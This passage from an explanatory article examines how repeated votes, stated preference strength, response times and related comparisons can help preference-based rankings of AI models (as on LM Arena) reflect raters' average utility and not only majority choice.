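where p is the person's chance of choosing A. The term p^k is the chance of choosing A k times in a row. With d votes, a project can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the average of the harmonic estimate is exactly their sum. The missing terms shrink exponentially as d grows. The necessary number of votes per person therefore grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), and halving Δ adds a roughly constant number of votes.

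### The harmonic estimate in the 30–70 example

The table gives the average estimate for each group and for everyone. The last column is the approximate chance of correctly putting A ahead with a budget of 30,000 votes, either one each from 30,000 people or ten each from 3,000.

| Votes per person | Strong minority (true gap +1) | Mild majority (true gap −0.25) | Everyone (true average +0.125) | Chance of putting A ahead |
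|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.24 | −0.12 | −0.0086 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | +0.36 | −0.17 | −0.0129 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | +0.44 | −0.20 | −0.0108 | 0.1% |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.22 | −0.0057 | 10% |
| 5 | +0.54 | −0.23 | +0.0008 | 56% |
| 10 | +0.68 | −0.25 | +0.032 | over 99.9% |
| 20 | +0.81 | −0.25 | +0.069 | over 99.9% |

The estimate's sign becomes correct at five votes per person, but the estimate is so close to zero that it would take about a million people to reliably tell it apart from zero. With ten votes each, the same budget would almost certainly give the right answer. A few repeats are enough to measure mild preferences, but strong ones need many more, because someone who chooses A 98% of the time usually gives the same five answers as someone who chooses it 99.9% of the time.

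Plain averaging isn't always worse. In this example, it puts A ahead from four votes each. It does worse in populations where its bias is larger than the difference it has to detect.

More consistent raters also need to be asked more times. Aiyer and Shao's upper limit on the bias of the harmonic estimate falls below 0.125 at six votes each when β is 1, but 66 votes each are needed when β is 4.

### Letting chance decide who repeats

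A project can lower the average number of votes by asking only some people for many repeats. Aiyer and Shao's randomised method draws a number of votes for each person, and the chance of drawing at least k is

ρ^(k−1)/k,

where ρ is a constant between σ(β) and 1. It then gives the later terms of the sum extra weight to make up for the people who stopped earlier. With their settings and β = 1, about 57% of people vote once, 18% vote twice and 25% vote three times or more. The average is about 2.3 votes however small Δ is, although the maximum still has to grow with log(1/Δ). With β = 4, the same settings would give an average of about 4.8.

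The randomised method's estimates are noisier because a few long sequences of votes count heavily, so it needs more people, but it can still use fewer votes overall. In one of Aiyer and Shao's simulations, it ranked all the models correctly 64% of the time with a million people and about 2.3 million votes. The harmonic method did so 60% of the time with 100,000 people casting 32 votes each, or 3.2 million votes in total.

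### Why no method can need fewer

In the opening table, two different populations gave the same results when each person voted twice. Aiyer and Shao's lower bound uses the same idea. If a person chooses A with probability p, the chance of a particular sequence of d votes, w of them for A, is p^w(1 − p)^(d−w), which is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The results for a population therefore depend only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d, called the first d *moments*. Populations with the same first d moments produce the same data, no matter how many people vote.

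Two populations with the same first d moments can still differ in their average gap in utility, because that gap depends on ln(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial. Aiyer and Shao prove that, for any d, some pair of these populations has opposite rankings. The possible difference in average utility within such a pair shrinks exponentially with d, so any method needs a number of votes per person proportional to log(1/Δ) to rule out pairs that differ by Δ.

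This is a worst case over all possible populations. The proof also allows a person's preferences on one task to be unrelated to their preferences on any other, so it doesn't apply if a project can learn about someone's taste from their other votes.

### When repeats mattered in the experiments

Aiyer and Shao first simulated five models and a population with strongly opposed preferences, using β = 1. The table shows the smallest number of votes per person, among those they tried, that gave the right ranking with unlimited people.

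| Smallest difference in average utility (Δ) | Plain averaging | Harmonic estimate | Randomised method, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 12 | 2.2 |

One vote each was enough when the difference was 0.02 or more. When Δ was fixed at 0.015, it was also enough until the population became quite divided.

Their other test used votes from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They sorted prompts into 30 groups, estimated how five models compared in each group, and scaled the results into utilities. With the actual mix of prompts, one vote per person and task gave the right ranking. Repeats were needed only after they reweighted the prompts to make the problem hard for plain averaging. Plain averaging then needed 96 votes, compared with four for the harmonic estimate.

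The Arena result suggests that single votes may often rank models correctly, but the test probably understates the problem. It pooled the votes of everyone who wrote similar prompts, so it measured differences between kinds of prompt but not between people who wrote the same kind. Differences between people would be hard to measure in the original data too, because an earlier Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

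### Whether people vote afresh each time

All these calculations assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, like separate tosses of the same biased coin. But people remember what they chose. If everyone repeated their first answer, ten votes per person would contain no more information than one.

The benefit can also disappear if only some people repeat their first answer from memory. Suppose these people give the same answer all ten times and the rest vote afresh each time. In the 30–70 example, the harmonic estimate would put B ahead again if more than about 56% of people in each group repeated their first answer. With five votes per person, that threshold would fall to about 4%.

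There is little evidence on how consistently people repeat their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their original preference 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. This fits the idea that people are more consistent when their preferences are stronger, but with only 75 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

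A self-agreement rate of 68% doesn't show whether a person's two votes were independent. Someone who votes afresh each time and picks A 80% of the time would agree with their earlier choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they remembered 36% of their answers and chose at random otherwise. A project could test for memory by varying the delay between votes. If people agree with themselves much more often after ten minutes than after two weeks, they are probably remembering their answers, although their tastes may also change over the longer delay.

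Swapping the positions of the two responses also helps, because it exposes raters who always choose the one on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this after a substantial delay, in a study where people rated how similar two responses were. The raters gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity ratings.

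### When consistency isn't strength

Even independent repeats measure only how consistently someone chooses. To infer strength of preference from consistency, Aiyer and Shao assume that β is the same for everyone. If the mild majority in the 30–70 example voted more carefully, with β = 7 instead of 4, they would choose B so consistently that even unlimited repeats would put B ahead.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a more basic objection. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with it, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats these improvements as equally important because people choose them equally often. Asking the same person again wouldn't help, since they would make the same choice every time in both cases.

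Asking the same person more than once has a serious problem as a way to measure utility. It works best when preferences are weak enough that the person sometimes changes their answer, but average utility matters most when some people have a great deal at stake.

### Asking how strong a preference is

A project could instead ask raters directly how strongly they prefer one response. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. They then trained models to predict these amounts instead of only which response won. The raters said the question made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer. If cost is proportional to time, a budget for 30,000 ordinary votes would buy about 27,300 to 28,300 votes that include amounts. If everyone voted twice, the same budget would cover only 15,000 first votes.

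A model trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts contain information that choices lack, but not that they measure utility, because nobody actually paid and the model was predicting the same kind of answer it had learned from.

The method is also less suited to comparing people than to comparing prompts. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation so that someone who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate, but this removes any real difference in how much people care overall. Their stated aim was to learn a developer's priorities, such as whether a medical error matters more than clumsy style, not to combine the preferences of people who disagree.

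Simpler scales add less information. MultiPref raters marked each preference as slight or clear. *ResponseRank* used these labels to measure preference strength, but accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four raters instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched standard training with about 30% fewer comparisons. But each comparison needed four votes, so the method used almost three times as many votes as standard training on single votes.

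Letting people say that they have no preference costs even less. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous votes between two options cannot show how many people had no clear preference and chose only because they had to. A "no preference" option identifies those people, so it could help distinguish a lukewarm population from a divided one. It doesn't show how much the people who do choose care.

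### Using response times

Response times cost almost nothing to record. The method of Echenique and colleagues converts them into strengths of preference, but it first has to estimate, mainly from the fastest responses, how much evidence people require before deciding.

The new method has worked well where decisions are simple. Echenique and colleagues tested it on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment now and $10 later. They measured how closely each estimate matched the average of the participants' individual preferences, where 1 is a perfect match. The new method reached about 0.998, while standard training levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is consistent but very small, because standard training was already nearly right.

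On MultiPref, response times didn't help. *ResponseRank* compared times only within each rater's own votes, so differences in speed between raters don't explain the failure. *ResponseRank* suggests that the extra questions raters had to answer, such as giving reasons for their choices, obscured the connection between speed and strength of preference. A project that uses response times should probably record the choice before asking anything else, and account for the length of the responses.

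### Different comparisons from the same person

A project can also learn how strongly someone feels by giving them related comparisons instead of exact repeats. In the college admissions example, it could show a student ten questions about paying for college, each with one answer that mentions the Pell Grant and one that doesn't. If the student values the information equally each time, the ten votes are as informative as ten votes on one comparison. The student can't just repeat a remembered choice, and the project covers ten prompts instead of one. But if the student's preference varies between questions, the project may mistake that variation for indifference.

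Related comparisons can also measure preferences that are too strong for repeats to measure well. Suppose one student values the grant information at 1 and another at 0.5, with β = 4. If two answers differ only in that information, the first student chooses the answer that includes it 98% of the time and the second 88%. Now suppose the project improves the other answer, perhaps by making it clearer and better organised, and both students value the improvements at 0.75. The first student then chooses the answer with the grant information 73% of the time and the second 27%. The project now needs far fewer votes to tell the students apart, because the comparison tests what each would give up for the information. But the project has to know how much each student values the improvements, and it can learn that only from more of their votes.
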